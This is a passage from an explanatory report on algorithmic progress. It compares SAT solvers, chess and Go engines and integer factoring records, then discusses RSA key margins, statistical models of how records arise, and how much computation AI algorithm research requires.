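SAT competitions provide the kind of evidence Grace trusted most, because the organisers choose the problems before anyone knows the results. She compared the best times on 189 industrial and handcrafted problems that appeared in two consecutive competitions between 2007 and 2011. On average, the best time fell by 19 percent a year. That is a speed-up of about 24 percent a year, close to the 22 percent that Koch and colleagues found for mixed-integer programming.

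The rate of improvement varied widely around this average. Solving times fell by 13 percent a year from 2007 to 2009 and by 36 percent a year from 2009 to 2011. The organisers changed computers for 2011, but Grace doubts that this explains the whole difference. Extrapolating from the first period would have predicted a fall of about a quarter over the next two years, but times fell by almost 60 percent.

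Individual problems varied even more. Some took almost no time compared with two years earlier, others took just as long, and a few took two to ten times longer. Hard problems tended to improve most. Those that originally took more than 100 seconds became 24 percent quicker each year, compared with 9 percent for those that took less than a second. Grace's weighting gives too much influence to problems that happened to be solved unusually quickly the first time, so the true rates are probably somewhat higher.

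Retrospective collections show much faster progress, as her warning about selection would suggest. The SAT researcher João Marques-Silva compiled one such table to illustrate how far solvers had come. It includes a problem that took more than 3,000 seconds to solve in 1994 and 0.01 seconds in 1996. It also includes one that no solver had finished by 2001, and that a program from 2008 still failed to solve in his later tests.

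Bixby calculated that in mixed-integer programming, a 2015 solver on a 1991 computer would beat a 1991 solver on a 2015 computer by a factor of about 400. Fichte and colleagues ran a similar comparison for SAT on real machines. Three solvers from 1996 to 2003 and three from 2016 to 2019 each attempted 200 problems on both a 1999 Pentium III and a 2019 server, with 15 minutes per problem. The table gives the average number of problems solved.

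| | 1999 computer | 2019 computer |
|---|---|---|
| Solvers from 1996–2003 | 53 | 80 |
| Solvers from 2016–2019 | 94 | 191 |

New solvers on the old computer did slightly better than old solvers on the new one. The two teams tied at 124 problems each when a problem counted as solved if any of a team's three solvers managed it. Fichte and colleagues conclude that algorithms have mattered at least as much as hardware, although they tested only one set of problems and had to choose one on which the old solvers had some chance.

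New hardware alone raised the number of problems solved by 27 and new solvers alone raised it by 41, but together they raised it by 138. This may partly reflect the choice of problems, since two speed-ups that multiply can bring many more problems under a time limit than either one alone. Some of the new algorithms also seem to depend on new machines. MapleSat19, which won the main SAT contest of 2019, solved 195 problems on the modern computer, while Grasp, a solver from 1996, solved 76. On the 1999 computer, MapleSat19 solved 77, only four more than Grasp. Fichte and colleagues suspect that its developers tuned it for modern hardware.

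## Chess, Go and factoring: steady records and changes of method

Chess programs, Go programs and methods for factoring large numbers have longer performance records than most solvers. Researchers in all three fields have replaced their main method at least once, so these records can show whether a smooth curve hides a few large changes.

### Chess: 50 points a year, then one jump

Chess programs have Elo ratings, as human players do. The gap between two ratings gives the stronger side's expected score, with a draw counting as half a win:

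expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−gap/400))

In the Elo rating system, a gap of 100 points gives the stronger player an expected score of 64 percent, and a gap of 400 gives 91 percent. The gap can't be calculated directly when one side wins every game. In *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* (2021), Hippke had an old engine, Rebel 6, play 1,000 games against the modern engine Stockfish, and Stockfish won them all. Comparing programs from distant decades therefore requires a series of intermediate opponents.

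In 1951, Alan Turing published the first program able to play a full game of chess. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* describes progress since then as "fairly regular". Grace estimates that the best programs gained about 50 Elo points a year over four decades. At that rate, each year's best program would score about 57 percent against the best of the year before.

Part of the gain came from faster computers, which let a program look further ahead. In the 1970s Ken Thompson played versions of his program Belle against each other to isolate the effect of speed. Each extra level of search added about 200 rating points up to a rating of 2,000, and less after that. A common rule of thumb among chess programmers is that doubling processor speed adds 60 points. If speed doubles every two years, hardware would account for 30 of the 50 points gained each year. Grace attributes about half of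 all progress to hardware, but calls the estimates very noisy.

The pattern changed after 2006. The Computer Chess Ratings List (CCRL) rates programs as if they ran on the same hardware, so its ratings mostly reflect software. The top rating jumped in 2006 and again in 2008, both times with a new version of the Rybka engine. It barely moved the other twelve times the leading program changed. Grace concludes that virtually all the progress between 2006 and 2013 came in one jump, with Deep Rybka 3 in 2008.

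Replying to a reader under *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* (2021), Hippke called the jump an artefact of the Swedish rating list. That list moved to faster computers at the same time, which raised the average program's rating by 120 points. But ratings also jumped on CCRL and a third list, which had not changed computers, so much of the gain was probably real. Rating lists do have artefacts, though, as in 2012, when all the top engines on the third list lost about 200 points at once, presumably because the raters had changed their method.

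The total gain over those seven years was not unusual. In 2013 the best engine was 256 points stronger than the Rybka of 2006 on equal hardware. If software had contributed half of the usual 50 points a year, it would have added 175. A forecast that extended the old trend would therefore have been somewhat too low for 2013 and missed both the jump and the flat years after it. Many programmers credit open-source engines with speeding up the field, and the author of Houdini, the top engine in 2013, acknowledged borrowing ideas from two of them. But Grace found no recent general burst of progress that sharing could explain.

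### A modern engine on old computers

*Measuring hardware overhang* (Hippke, 2020) tested the contribution of software more directly by estimating how old a computer could be and still play at world-champion level with a modern program. IBM's Deep Blue, which beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, was a supercomputer with 480 special chess chips. Hippke imitated slower machines by limiting the number of positions that Stockfish 8, an engine from 2016, could examine. The engine still reached Kasparov's rating of 2,850 at the speed of a 486, an ordinary desktop processor from 1994.

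The 2021 version replaced general measures of processor speed with Stockfish's measured speed on real old computers. This moved the date to 1997, but the PC engines in use at the time did not reach that level until around 2006. Better software was therefore equivalent to about ten years of hardware progress. Matching speeds to years is uncertain by a factor of a few, and Hippke did not reproduce the small memories of old machines.

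Hippke also measured how much strength Stockfish 8 loses each time its computation is halved. The table groups the twelve halvings in fours.

| Positions examined per move | Rating | Average loss per halving |
|---|---|---|
| 17.5 million to 1.1 million | 3,302 to 3,205 | 24 points |
| 1.1 million to 68,000 | 3,205 to 2,802 | 101 points |
| 68,000 to 4,300 | 2,802 to 1,903 | 225 points |

Extra computation helps a weak player far more than a strong one, although individual steps are noisy. Software's measured share of progress therefore depends on the playing strength chosen as the target. By 2020, Stockfish 11 was about 150 points stronger than Stockfish 8 at the speed of current machines. At the top of Hippke's range, where doubling computation adds about 14 points, Stockfish 8 would need some 11 doublings to catch up, or 22 years of hardware progress at one doubling every two years. At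 the bottom of the range, a single doubling adds more than 150 points. Software looks dominant when the target is superhuman play, and much less important when it is the level of a good club player. A figure such as "half from hardware" is an average over these different ranges of strength.

Chess engines then changed how they judged positions. Older engines scored each position with handwritten rules about factors such as material and king safety. In December 2017 Google DeepMind's AlphaZero, which had trained a neural network by playing against itself, beat Stockfish 8 with 28 wins, 72 draws and no losses. That score implies a lead of about 100 rating points, or two years of progress at the old rate, though AlphaZero ran on specialised AI chips. Stockfish adopted a small neural network in 2020.

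Neural networks would have been less useful to earlier programmers. Hippke found that Leela Chess Zero, which uses a neural network, needs about twice as much computation as Stockfish 8 to reach a rating of 3,000 on a 1990s processor, and some old machines could not run a large network. Part of the apparent software progress in chess therefore comes from adapting to new hardware, as it did for the satisfiability solver that lost most of its lead on a 1999 computer.

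### Go: a stone a year, then AlphaGo

Go players measure strength in ranks, and each rank is worth roughly one handicap stone, a free move for the weaker player at the start. Grace estimates that programs gained about one stone a year for three decades.

Early progress in computer Go was uneven. Until 2000, the winner of an annual computer tournament could play strong young amateurs for prizes that grew as the handicap shrank. The smallest handicap at which a program had won fell from 17 stones to 13 in one year and later went three years without changing. On average, it fell by a little under one stone a year. Many of the other early figures are guesses, because programs rarely entered human tournaments. From 2009, results from an online Go server are more reliable, and the program Zen19 gained close to one rank a year there.

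In between, Go programs had changed their method. They had always judged unfinished positions poorly because handwritten rules worked badly. In 2006 Rémi Coulom's Crazy Stone and other programs began to judge a move by playing many random games from it to the end and counting the wins. They played more of these games from the moves that were doing best, which gradually built up a search tree. This method, Monte Carlo tree search, also made good use of faster computers. At moderate levels of computing power, a program with twice the power of an otherwise identical opponent won about 65 percent of games, with smaller gains at higher levels.

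By March 2013, Crazy Stone could beat Yoshio Ishida, a former professional champion, with a four-stone handicap. If programs improved by one stone a year, they would match him in 2017 and the best active players perhaps a year or two later. Coulom guessed in 2014 that beating a top professional without a handicap might take another ten years.

DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo beat the European champion Fan Hui 5–0 in October 2015 and Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players in the world, 4–1 in March 2016. It kept the tree search used by earlier Go programs but added neural networks, one to suggest promising moves and one to estimate who was winning.

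The straight line was therefore one to three years too late, but more accurate than a leading expert's guess. However, it would not have predicted such a sudden gain. AlphaGo gave existing programs four handicap stones and still won 77 percent of its games against Crazy Stone. A single new program was more than four stones ahead of its rivals, which is over four years of progress at the usual rate. Some of that lead came from more hardware, as the version that played Fan Hui used more than a thousand processors and 176 graphics chips. But Coulom would have needed neural networks as well as a larger computer to match it.

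### Factoring: three methods in fifty years

Factoring a number means finding the primes that multiply to give it. RSA, an encryption system from 1977, relies on this being hard for the product of two large primes. Grace calculates that the largest number factored grew by about 5.5 digits a year, from around 20 digits in the 1970s to more than 220.

These records alone are weak evidence of how much algorithms improved, because the computation used to set each one also rose roughly ten-thousandfold between 1990 and about 2010. Separating the effects of better algorithms from those of more computation requires looking at the methods.

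All the main methods search for two squares that leave the same remainder when divided by N, the number to factor. For example, if N is 1,081, dividing 33² by N leaves 8, and dividing 37² by N leaves 288. Neither remainder is a square, but their product is 2,304, which is 48². Dividing 33 × 37 by N leaves 140, so 140² and 48² leave the same remainder. So 1,081 divides 140² − 48², which equals (140 − 48) × (140 + 48), or 92 × 188. The largest number that divides both 92 and 1,081 is 23, and 1,081 = 23 × 47.

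To factor a number N with hundreds of digits, a program needs a huge collection of remainders that factor into small primes, some of which it can multiply together to make a square. Smaller remainders are more likely to factor this way, so the methods differ mainly in how they produce small candidates and how quickly they test them. The continued-fraction method produces small remainders but tests them one at a time. The quadratic sieve finds the useful ones in bulk, much as one finds primes by crossing out multiples. The number field sieve works in two number systems at once, which makes the candidates far smaller when N is large.

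Mathematicians describe the work with the formula

L[a, c] = e^(c·(ln N)^a·(ln ln N)^(1−a))

Here a = 1 would mean that running time grows exponentially with the number of digits, and a = 0 would mean that it grows polynomially. The table applies the formula to numbers of three sizes, ignoring smaller factors. A 2048-bit number has 617 digits.

| Method | Date | Growth rate | 100 digits | 250 digits | 617 digits |
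|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continued fractions | 1970 | L[1/2, 1.41] | 5 × 10²¹ | 10³⁷ | 2 × 10⁶² |
| Quadratic sieve | 1981 | L[1/2, 1] | 2 × 10¹⁵ | 2 × 10²⁶ | 10⁴⁴ |
| Number field sieve | about 1990 | L[1/3, 1.92] | 7 × 10¹⁵ | 7 × 10²³ | 10³⁵ |

The number field sieve has no advantage over the quadratic sieve at 100 digits, but it reduces the work almost 300-fold at 250 digits and about a billionfold at 617. When John Pollard proposed the idea in 1988, the largest numbers people could factor were near the size at which the two methods perform equally well. The new method therefore took over gradually as the numbers grew, and it prevented a slowdown in factoring records without causing a noticeable jump.

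No method with a better growth rate has replaced the number field sieve in practice for more than thirty years, and the trend of 5.5 more digits a year has not held. A team factored the 232-digit RSA-768 in December 2009. At that rate, the record would have reached about 324 digits by September 2026, but it stood at 270. It fell short because each additional ten digits now takes about three times the work. RSA-240 took some 900 years of processor time in 2019 and RSA-250 about 2,700 in 2020, according to *Is RSA broken?* (2026), a website that tracks the records. Adding 5.5 digits a year would require 1.8 times as much computation every year, while computing power that doubles every two years grows by a factor of only 1.4 a year.

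### The records of 2026

After RSA-250 was factored, nobody set a new record for more than six years. Emmanuel Thomé, who helped factor it, told Hall that RSA-260 should take roughly three times as much computation as RSA-250 (*What's the tech behind this new record-setting crypto crack?*). Eric Lu, an engineer at the AI company Cognition, factored RSA-260 on 3 September 2026.

Lu factored RSA-260 with the number field sieve, as kjfriedo explains in the Slovak news item *Bolo faktorizované RSA-260, k novému rekordu pomohli GPU a AI agenti*. The advance was in engineering. With help from AI coding agents, Lu moved the heaviest parts of an open-source program to graphics chips and made the main stage, sieving, about ten times cheaper than in earlier published work. The whole computation took about 4,900 chip-days, worth an estimated $414,000, but finished in two weeks because many chips ran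 in parallel.

Sixteen days later the record rose again. Weis (2026), in *RSA-896*, reports factoring a 270-digit number with Anthropic's Claude. Eisele (2026), in *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?*, adds that Claude adapted existing software to graphics chips and that the run took ten days and about 30 chip-years. The record rose by 20 digits within a month. Every ten extra digits triple the work, so a tenfold saving in work allows about 20 more digits. Better use of known methods and new chips could therefore account for most of the rise.

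In November, Google DeepMind's AI agents, working with cryptographers, found two ways to make attacks on old 1024-bit RSA keys cheaper, though keys of 2048 bits or more remain secure (Kovacs, 2026, *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack*). Most security systems had abandoned 1024-bit keys long before.

The other result was theoretical. The growth rate of the number field sieve rests on unproved assumptions, and the best fully proved rate had been of the L[1/2] type since 1992. Google's AI system Cogentic proved a rate of the L[1/3] type, the first such change in 34 years. The constant c in the proof is 105 instead of about 1.9, as Faisal (2026) reports in *Google's Cogentic AI Posts Six Math Proofs in a Day*. The proved method therefore becomes competitive only for numbers of around 60 trillion bits, and the result does not affect the security of any key.

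### Encryption as a bet against sudden advances

People who set encryption standards have to forecast algorithmic progress. They choose a key length by estimating the work the best known attack would need and adding a margin. For RSA, the recommended minimum is 2048 bits. John D. Cook (2026), in *New RSA number factored*, estimates that breaking such a key would take roughly ten billion times as much work as factoring RSA-260, assuming factoring algorithms stay the same.

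That margin is generous if progress is gradual. A factor of ten billion is about 33 doublings, or 66 years of hardware progress at one doubling every two years. Another tenfold saving like Lu's would shorten that by about seven years. But replacing the quadratic sieve with the number field sieve reduced the work for a 2048-bit number by a factor of about a billion. Another change of method of that size would reduce the margin from ten billion to about ten.

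Longer keys would protect against only some advances. If someone found a factoring method whose number of steps grew as the cube of the key length, doubling the length would make an attack only eight times harder. Peter Shor published a polynomial-time method in 1994, but it needs a large quantum computer that nobody has built. The US standards agency NIST plans to discourage RSA after 2030 and disallow it after 2035, so that users can switch before such a machine exists.

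Such a warning is unusual. Nobody has proved that factoring is hard for ordinary computers, so confidence in RSA comes from decades of failed attempts to find a fast method. An advance would also expose old secrets, because an eavesdropper can store encrypted files today and read them once a method exists. Eisele gives the example of a design that has to stay confidential for ten years, whose owner is relying on nobody finding a fast method in that time.

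Researchers have had less time to build such confidence in newer systems. HAWK, a signature scheme that NIST was considering as a standard, had survived two years of expert review when an Anthropic model found a hidden symmetry in it after about 60 hours of work. Birch (2026), in *AI and Crypto, Friends and Foes*, reports that the work needed to break the smallest test version fell from about 2⁶⁴ operations to 2³⁸, a factor of 67 million. The designers withdrew the scheme. Confidence in lattice-based standards, the subject of Anthropic's November result, rests on the same kind of evidence as confidence in RSA, but researchers have spent less time trying to break them.

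In late November 2026, rumors called into question the assumption that factoring is hard for ordinary computers. BigGo Finance's *Rumors Swirl That AI Has Cracked RSA* (2026) reports that Scott Aaronson wrote that he had heard from several credible sources that OpenAI or Anthropic might have found a polynomial-time factoring method for such machines. He could not confirm the details, and neither company had commented. Matishak and Martin's *Feds* (2026) reports that on 2 December, American security agencies said AI companies had disclosed discoveries that affected "some cryptographic systems currently in use" but posed no immediate and widespread threat.

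A day later the chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) confirmed that the discovery was new and valid, but would not identify the algorithms. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*, reports that he also declined to say whether it involved quantum computers. The public evidence therefore does not show whether factoring has become easier. NCSC's *Cryptographic agility* (2026), published the same week, warns that cryptography is developing "more quickly than we are used to". Cryptographic agility means building systems so that their owners can replace one encryption algorithm with another, which limits the damage if any one of them proves insecure.

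## How irregular advances can add up to a steady trend

Forecasts of computing in general depend on many problems, and sudden advances on each can still add up to a smooth trend. This may happen because the advances average out, because researchers keep searching harder, or because better hardware keeps making new methods practical. Anyone who relies on RSA, however, depends on the difficulty of a single problem, factoring large numbers, so one discovery could make decades of gradual progress irrelevant.

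### Averaging over many problems

Suppose the algorithms for one problem improve smoothly by a factor of 32 per decade, which is a doubling every two years. The algorithms for another problem stay the same until someone makes a discovery that speeds them up 32-fold, and such discoveries come at random, once a decade on average. In the long run, both problems gain five doublings per decade. In any particular decade they can differ enormously, because the number of discoveries, k, follows the Poisson distribution, the standard formula for events that happen at random. When one event is expected, the formula is

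probability of k discoveries = 1 ÷ (e × k!)

where e is about 2.718.

| Discoveries in ten years | Probability | Total gain |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 37% | none |
| 1 | 37% | 32-fold |
| 2 | 18% | about 1,000-fold |
| 3 or more | 8% | about 33,000-fold or more |

A forecaster who predicts a 32-fold gain for the irregular problem will be right 37 percent of the time and otherwise wrong by a factor of at least 32.

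Forecasting is much more reliable across 100 irregular problems whose discoveries are independent. Researchers can expect about 100 discoveries in a decade, with a standard deviation of 10, or 1 ± 0.1 per problem. Each discovery brings five doublings, so the average gain is 5 ± 0.5 doublings, which is 32-fold within a factor of about 1.4. *A Model of Research, Patenting, and Productivity Growth* (Kortum, 1994) describes an economy with infinitely many products, which makes total progress exactly predictable even though research on each product succeeds or fails at random.

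Averaging the doublings gives the geometric mean of the speedups, which describes a typical problem, but some users gain much less. For example, a program might run 100 such algorithms in sequence, each initially taking the same time. After ten years about 37 of them are no faster, so the program still takes 38 percent of its original time and is only 2.6 times as fast. The arithmetic mean of the speedups, on the other hand, overstates the typical improvement. If one of the 100 problems has four discoveries, it improves a millionfold and alone adds about 10,000 to that mean.

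Progress on a single problem can also be smooth if it comes in many small steps. The NanoGPT speedrun is a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed level of accuracy as fast as possible on eight of Nvidia's H100 chips. METR (2026) counted 77 records between May 2024 and March 2026, which cut the training time about 31-fold, from 45 minutes to 1.43. The average record made training only 4.6 percent faster. If steps of that size came at random, with an average of 77 over the same period, the total gain would vary by a factor of about 1.5, hardly more than for 100 problems with one large jump each. The real records varied in size, so the true variation is probably somewhat larger.

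Averaging works less well if one discovery advances many problems. If the 100 problems form ten groups of ten, and each discovery helps a whole group, the typical gain varies by a factor of 3 instead of 1.4. If all 100 advance together, there is a 37 percent chance that a decade brings no progress. Real problems are linked in this way. For example, an improvement for 3SUM carries over to more than a dozen others. Problems can also advance together because the same searcher works on them, as in October 2026, when a single AI system improved several unrelated algorithm families at once. Kortum's model excludes this clustering by assuming that researchers cannot choose which product their next idea will concern, but in practice they crowd into whatever looks promising, as they did in linear programming after 1984.

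If one important problem counts for half the total and the other 99 share the rest, the uncertainty rises to a factor of nearly 6, and adding more small problems barely reduces it.

Averaging removes chance variation around the rate of discovery, but it can't keep that rate from falling. In Sherry and Thompson's survey, the rate fell steeply after the 1970s.

### Searching harder for each record

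A simple model of search explains why advances might become rarer even if nothing else changes. Treat each attempt to find a better algorithm as a random draw, and count it as an advance only if it beats every earlier attempt. The hundredth attempt has a 1 in 100 chance of being a record, because any of the hundred is equally likely to be the best. Jones (2022), in *Recipes and Economic Growth*, compares this to the weather: if the climate is stable, the chance that today is the hottest of K days is 1/K. Adding up these chances gives the expected number of records in N attempts, as *Extremes and Records* (2019) shows:

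1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/N ≈ ln N + 0.58

A hundred attempts therefore produce about 5 records, and 10,000 produce about 10. With a constant 100 attempts a year, researchers would set about 5 records in the first year, 0.7 in the second and 0.1 in the tenth.

Each new record takes about 2.7 times as many total attempts as the one before. So if the number of attempts grows by a constant percentage each year, records come at a steady average rate. For example, if the number of attempts doubles every two years, a problem gains a record about every three years.

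Kortum (1997), in *Research, Patenting, and Technological Change*, used such a model to explain an apparent paradox in the American economy. Research employment had risen sixfold in four decades, while the number of patents per year and the growth of productivity had stayed roughly constant. In the 1994 version, an idea earns a patent only if it beats all earlier ideas for the same product, which leads to the formula

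new patents per year = number of products × this year's research ÷ all past research

If research grows by 5 percent a year, each year's research eventually settles at about 5 percent of all past research. Each product then gains a patent about every 20 years, however large the research effort has become. Bloom and colleagues found that chip progress needed ever more researchers, which fits this pattern.

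A sudden increase in effort should bring a burst of records that fades. After fifty years of constant effort on a problem, the expected wait for a new record is about fifty years. If researchers then work ten times as hard, the wait falls to five years, but ten years later it has tripled to fifteen. AI systems may now be causing such an increase. METR's *How much has discovery accelerated?* (August 2026) looked for changes in the pace of discovery around January 2026. According to the findings quoted by Human Progress, the discovery of security flaws had accelerated sharply and that of mathematical results somewhat, but optimisations showed no dramatic change. The data cover only public discoveries and predate the results of October. AI agents collected the data, so METR warns that some mistakes probably remain.

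### How large the records are

The distribution that attempts come from affects the size of the gains but not the expected number of records. Kortum found that steady percentage gains require a Pareto distribution, in which very good results are rare but not extremely rare. The table compares a Pareto distribution in which a result ten times as good is a hundred times as rare with an exponential distribution, where the chance of an outstanding result falls much faster. The standard deviations follow from a formula in *Record statistics of a strongly correlated time series* (2017).

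| Attempts | Expected records | Standard deviation | Best result, Pareto | Best result, exponential |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5.2 | 1.9 | 1 | 1 |
| 10,000 | 9.8 | 2.9 | 10 | 1.9 |
| 1 million | 14.4 | 3.6 | 100 | 2.8 |

The last two columns compare the best result with the best from 100 attempts. Every hundredfold increase in attempts brings another tenfold gain if the distribution is Pareto, but a smaller percentage gain each time if it is exponential.

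Algorithms with a lower bound can improve even less. If the quality of each attempt is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, the best of 100 attempts will be about 0.99 and the best of 10,000 about 0.9999. New records can therefore keep arriving steadily while improving the result by only about 1 percent.

Jones explains how steady percentage gains could arise without the Pareto distribution. New ideas often combine existing ones, and 10 ingredients allow about a thousand combinations, 20 about a million and 40 about a trillion. If the number of ingredients grows exponentially and researchers can evaluate all their combinations, the number of attempts rises fast enough for the best result to improve exponentially, even if outstanding results are very rare. Solvers and language models both combine many techniques, so the idea seems relevant to them. But trying every combination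 soon becomes impossible, and most are presumably useless.

Jones predicts a rising flow of valuable ideas, whereas Kortum predicts a constant one. Jones points out that yearly numbers of patents and academic publications have risen substantially. Marginal Revolution's *Growth is getting harder to find, not ideas* (2026) summarises a study of American firms over 45 years, which found that patents per unit of research rose. Both findings count against a simple record model, though patents are an imperfect measure because legal rules and business strategy also affect what companies file.

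The NanoGPT speedrun does not fit the simple model either. Contestants set 20 records in roughly the first eight months and 57 in the next fourteen, so the pace increased. If every attempt were an independent draw from one pool, 77 records would take about 10³³ attempts. But contestants start from the best existing program and change part of it. If the program had ten parts that people could improve separately, about 12,000 attempts would be enough. Nobody knows how many attempts contestants actually made because, as METR notes, failed attempts are not recorded.

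The speedrun's steady progress also depended partly on ideas that other researchers had already accumulated, since many records drew on discoveries made elsewhere. METR attributes a 6.7-fold gain to techniques that contestants imported directly from papers or software libraries, a 3-fold gain to techniques they adapted, and only a 1.6-fold gain to those they invented. One record made training 30 percent faster mostly by switching to a newly released library. Later records relied less on imports, and a third of those set after January 2025 used techniques that contestants had invented.

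### Hanson's puzzle

Hardware progress might also determine how fast algorithms improve. In a 2013 post on the blog Overcoming Bias, the economist Robin Hanson asked why hardware and algorithms had improved at similar rates. Hardware had become about a million times cheaper in four decades. Judging from a draft of Grace's study, he thought typical rates for algorithms were well within a factor of two of hardware rates. Yet huge companies with coordinated research made chips, while algorithms seemed to come from "many small artisans who watch and copy each other".

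Hanson considered four explanations:

- Both are digital technologies, so engineers can reason about them formally. But many other digital technologies have improved much more slowly.
- Both fields benefit from better software tools. But people in the two fields do not usually give tools much of the credit.
- New algorithms make each generation of chips possible. Hanson had not heard this account of chip progress.
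- Better hardware lets researchers test more ideas for algorithms. This seemed to him to fit what he knew of how people design algorithms.

The last explanation led him to a testable prediction that algorithms that run one step at a time would improve more slowly, because single processors had stopped getting much faster. Parallel algorithms would keep their pace until parallel hardware, which was still improving, slowed too. He also concluded that governments should subsidise hardware research rather than algorithm research, since better algorithms would follow anyway, if a little later.

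The history of classical algorithms does not support the prediction. Progress on exact serial algorithms peaked in the 1970s, about thirty years before processor speeds stalled. Progress on parallel algorithms peaked in the 1980s, although parallel hardware has improved enormously since. The evidence from solvers is mixed. Linear programming solvers stalled around 2004, about when processor speeds did, but mixed-integer and satisfiability solvers kept improving. Researchers can prove a better worst-case growth rate on paper, so hardware probably matters more in fields where researchers judge new methods by running them.

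Readers of Overcoming Bias questioned how different the two industries were. One argued that universities also organise research on a large scale, with a constant supply of graduate students who have to publish. Another pointed out that chip makers need algorithms to lay out circuits, prepare the patterns they print and find defects. A sceptic replied that existing programs could design much smaller chips, and that progress now depended on physicists and chemists.

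A common cause, such as a growing supply of trained researchers or faster communication between them, could drive progress in both hardware and algorithms. But other technologies had the same advantages and improved far more slowly, so this explanation would also have to show why computing improved faster.

The similarity may be largely due to the choice of examples. Hanson quoted the production-planning problem and several physics simulations, the kind of success stories that Grace had warned about. In Sherry and Thompson's broader sample, for inputs of a million, the median algorithm family improved only about half as fast as processors. If typical algorithms did not keep pace with hardware, there is much less coincidence to explain.

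### Old ideas on new machines

A few days after his post, Hanson added that people might already have known better algorithms that did not work well on small machines. A reader made a similar point by quoting the programmer Rob Pike's rule that "fancy algorithms are slow when n is small, and n is usually small." On this view, faster computers let people tackle larger problems, which made those algorithms worth using.

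Neural networks are the clearest case of a method that had to wait for suitable hardware. *The Hardware Lottery* (Hooker, 2020) dates backpropagation, the standard method for training them, to 1963, and reports that it was reinvented in 1976 and 1988. LeCun's convolutional networks used it by 1989, but ordinary processors were too slow at multiplying matrices to train networks with many layers, and attempts to build special hardware failed for lack of a market. In the 2000s, researchers began to use graphics chips, which manufacturers had developed for games and animation. In 2012, a Google team used 16,000 processor cores to train a network to recognise cats. A year later, another team did the same task with two cores and four graphics chips.

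Hardware determined when these ideas succeeded, but it did not make progress smooth, because the switch to graphics chips was sudden. Hardware growth would produce steady algorithmic progress in this way only if many ideas already existed, each needing a slightly larger machine than the last.

A single method can also produce a smooth trend if its gain depends on scale. Shamos's algorithm for maximum subarray is about 50,000 times faster than its predecessor on a list of a million numbers. If users double the length of their lists every two years, it will be about 1.3 million times faster than its predecessor after ten years, a 26-fold rise in measured progress without any new discovery. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that something similar happened in language models, where regular growth in computation may explain more of the measured algorithmic progress than a regular supply of innovations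 does. A forecaster who extends such a trend implicitly assumes that computation will keep growing.

### How much computation algorithm research needs

Most direct evidence on whether researchers need more computation to find better algorithms comes from AI. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) examined 36 innovations in pretraining, the main stage of training, that the developers of Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 had used. He added up the computation for the experiments in each original paper. The experiments behind the Transformer, the network design used in most modern language models, took about 4 × 10¹⁹ operations, which one H100 chip at full speed could do in 11 hours.

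A quarter of the innovations needed almost no computation, often because they only made the same calculation more efficient. Among the rest, the computation needed grew about 2.5-fold a year (95 percent confidence interval: 1.9 to 3.4). Computation per dollar grew about 1.3-fold a year, so spending per innovation roughly doubled annually. If the trend continues to 2028, the median innovation in this group will need 10²⁴ operations, 25,000 times as many as the Transformer needed.

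These figures show how much computation researchers used, not how much they needed. About half of the innovations would still have been possible with only eight H100 chips, or with only the computation used to train GPT-2, a 2019 language model. Barnett therefore doubts that limits on computation alone would slow progress dramatically. However, his totals leave out failed experiments and later tests at larger scale. Small experiments can also be costly once labour is included. The Decoder reports METR's estimate that people spend about $2,500 in computation and working time for each 1 percent speed-up in the NanoGPT contest.

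Companies' budgets suggest that the computation missing from published papers is substantial. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimated that the final training of released models accounted for 9.6 percent of research and development spending on computation at OpenAI, 12.3 percent at Z.ai and 22.6 percent at MiniMax. The rest paid for experiments, synthetic data, unreleased models and other research, so not all of it went into finding better algorithms.

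Larger budgets do not necessarily buy more attempts, because each attempt can also require more computation. OpenAI's spending on computation for research and development rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025, according to Epoch AI. If each dollar also bought 1.3 to 1.5 times as much computation, the total amount of computation grew 2.3- to 2.7-fold. That is close to the 2.5-fold yearly growth in computation per innovation that Barnett found. By this rough estimate, OpenAI could run about as many experiments of that kind in 2025 as in 2024. In the record model, advances become rarer over time if the number of attempts per year stays constant, unless researchers get better at choosing what to try.

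It is unclear whether more or better researchers could make up for a shortage of computation. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) looked at how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek divided their resources between staff and research computation from 2014 to 2024. They estimated the elasticity of substitution, which measures how strongly a firm shifts from one input to the other when relative prices change. A value above 1 means one input can largely replace the other, and a value of 0 means extra staff achieve nothing without extra computation.

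Whitfill and Wu estimated 2.58 when they measured computation in total operations, but −0.10, statistically indistinguishable from 0, when they counted how many experiments near the size of the largest models each firm could afford. The estimates differ because computation became cheaper relative to wages while experiments at the largest scale became more expensive. Neither estimate is reliable, since the study has only 27 yearly observations and assumes, based on a single report about OpenAI in 2024, that research computation was always a third of training computation.

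Later models have not settled the matter. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) lists computation for experiments among several possible bottlenecks, along with human labour and data. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) leaves this bottleneck out of its model and calls for further research on the roles of computation. If large experiments are necessary, algorithmic progress in AI will probably slow when companies can no longer expand their computing budgets. If small experiments and careful reasoning can replace them, progress could continue for some time after computation stops growing.

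## Neural networks: estimates of a steady yearly gain

Algorithmic progress is harder to measure for neural networks than for the problems in Sherry and Thompson's survey. Computer scientists can calculate how many steps a method needs to sort a list correctly. But a network that labels photographs is right only some of the time, and nobody can calculate in advance how much training it will need to be right 80 percent of the time. Researchers therefore pick a level of performance that some network has already reached, and measure how much less computation later networks need to match it.

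Comparing scores directly would be less informative. Hernandez and Brown point out that raising accuracy from 94.99 to 99.99 percent is far more impressive than raising it from 89 to 94, though both are five-point gains. Record scores also often come from larger networks and longer training, so scores can rise without any improvement in method.

### Effective compute

If a 2023 method needs 100 units of computation to reach a certain score and a 2025 method needs 10, the newer method is ten times as efficient. A developer who uses 50 units with the newer method has an effective compute of 500, because the 2023 method would have needed about 500 units to do as well. Hernandez and Brown made this calculation for the largest AI experiments, which used 300,000 times as much computation in 2018 as in 2012. Image-recognition methods had become 25 times as efficient, so effective compute had grown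 7.5 million-fold.

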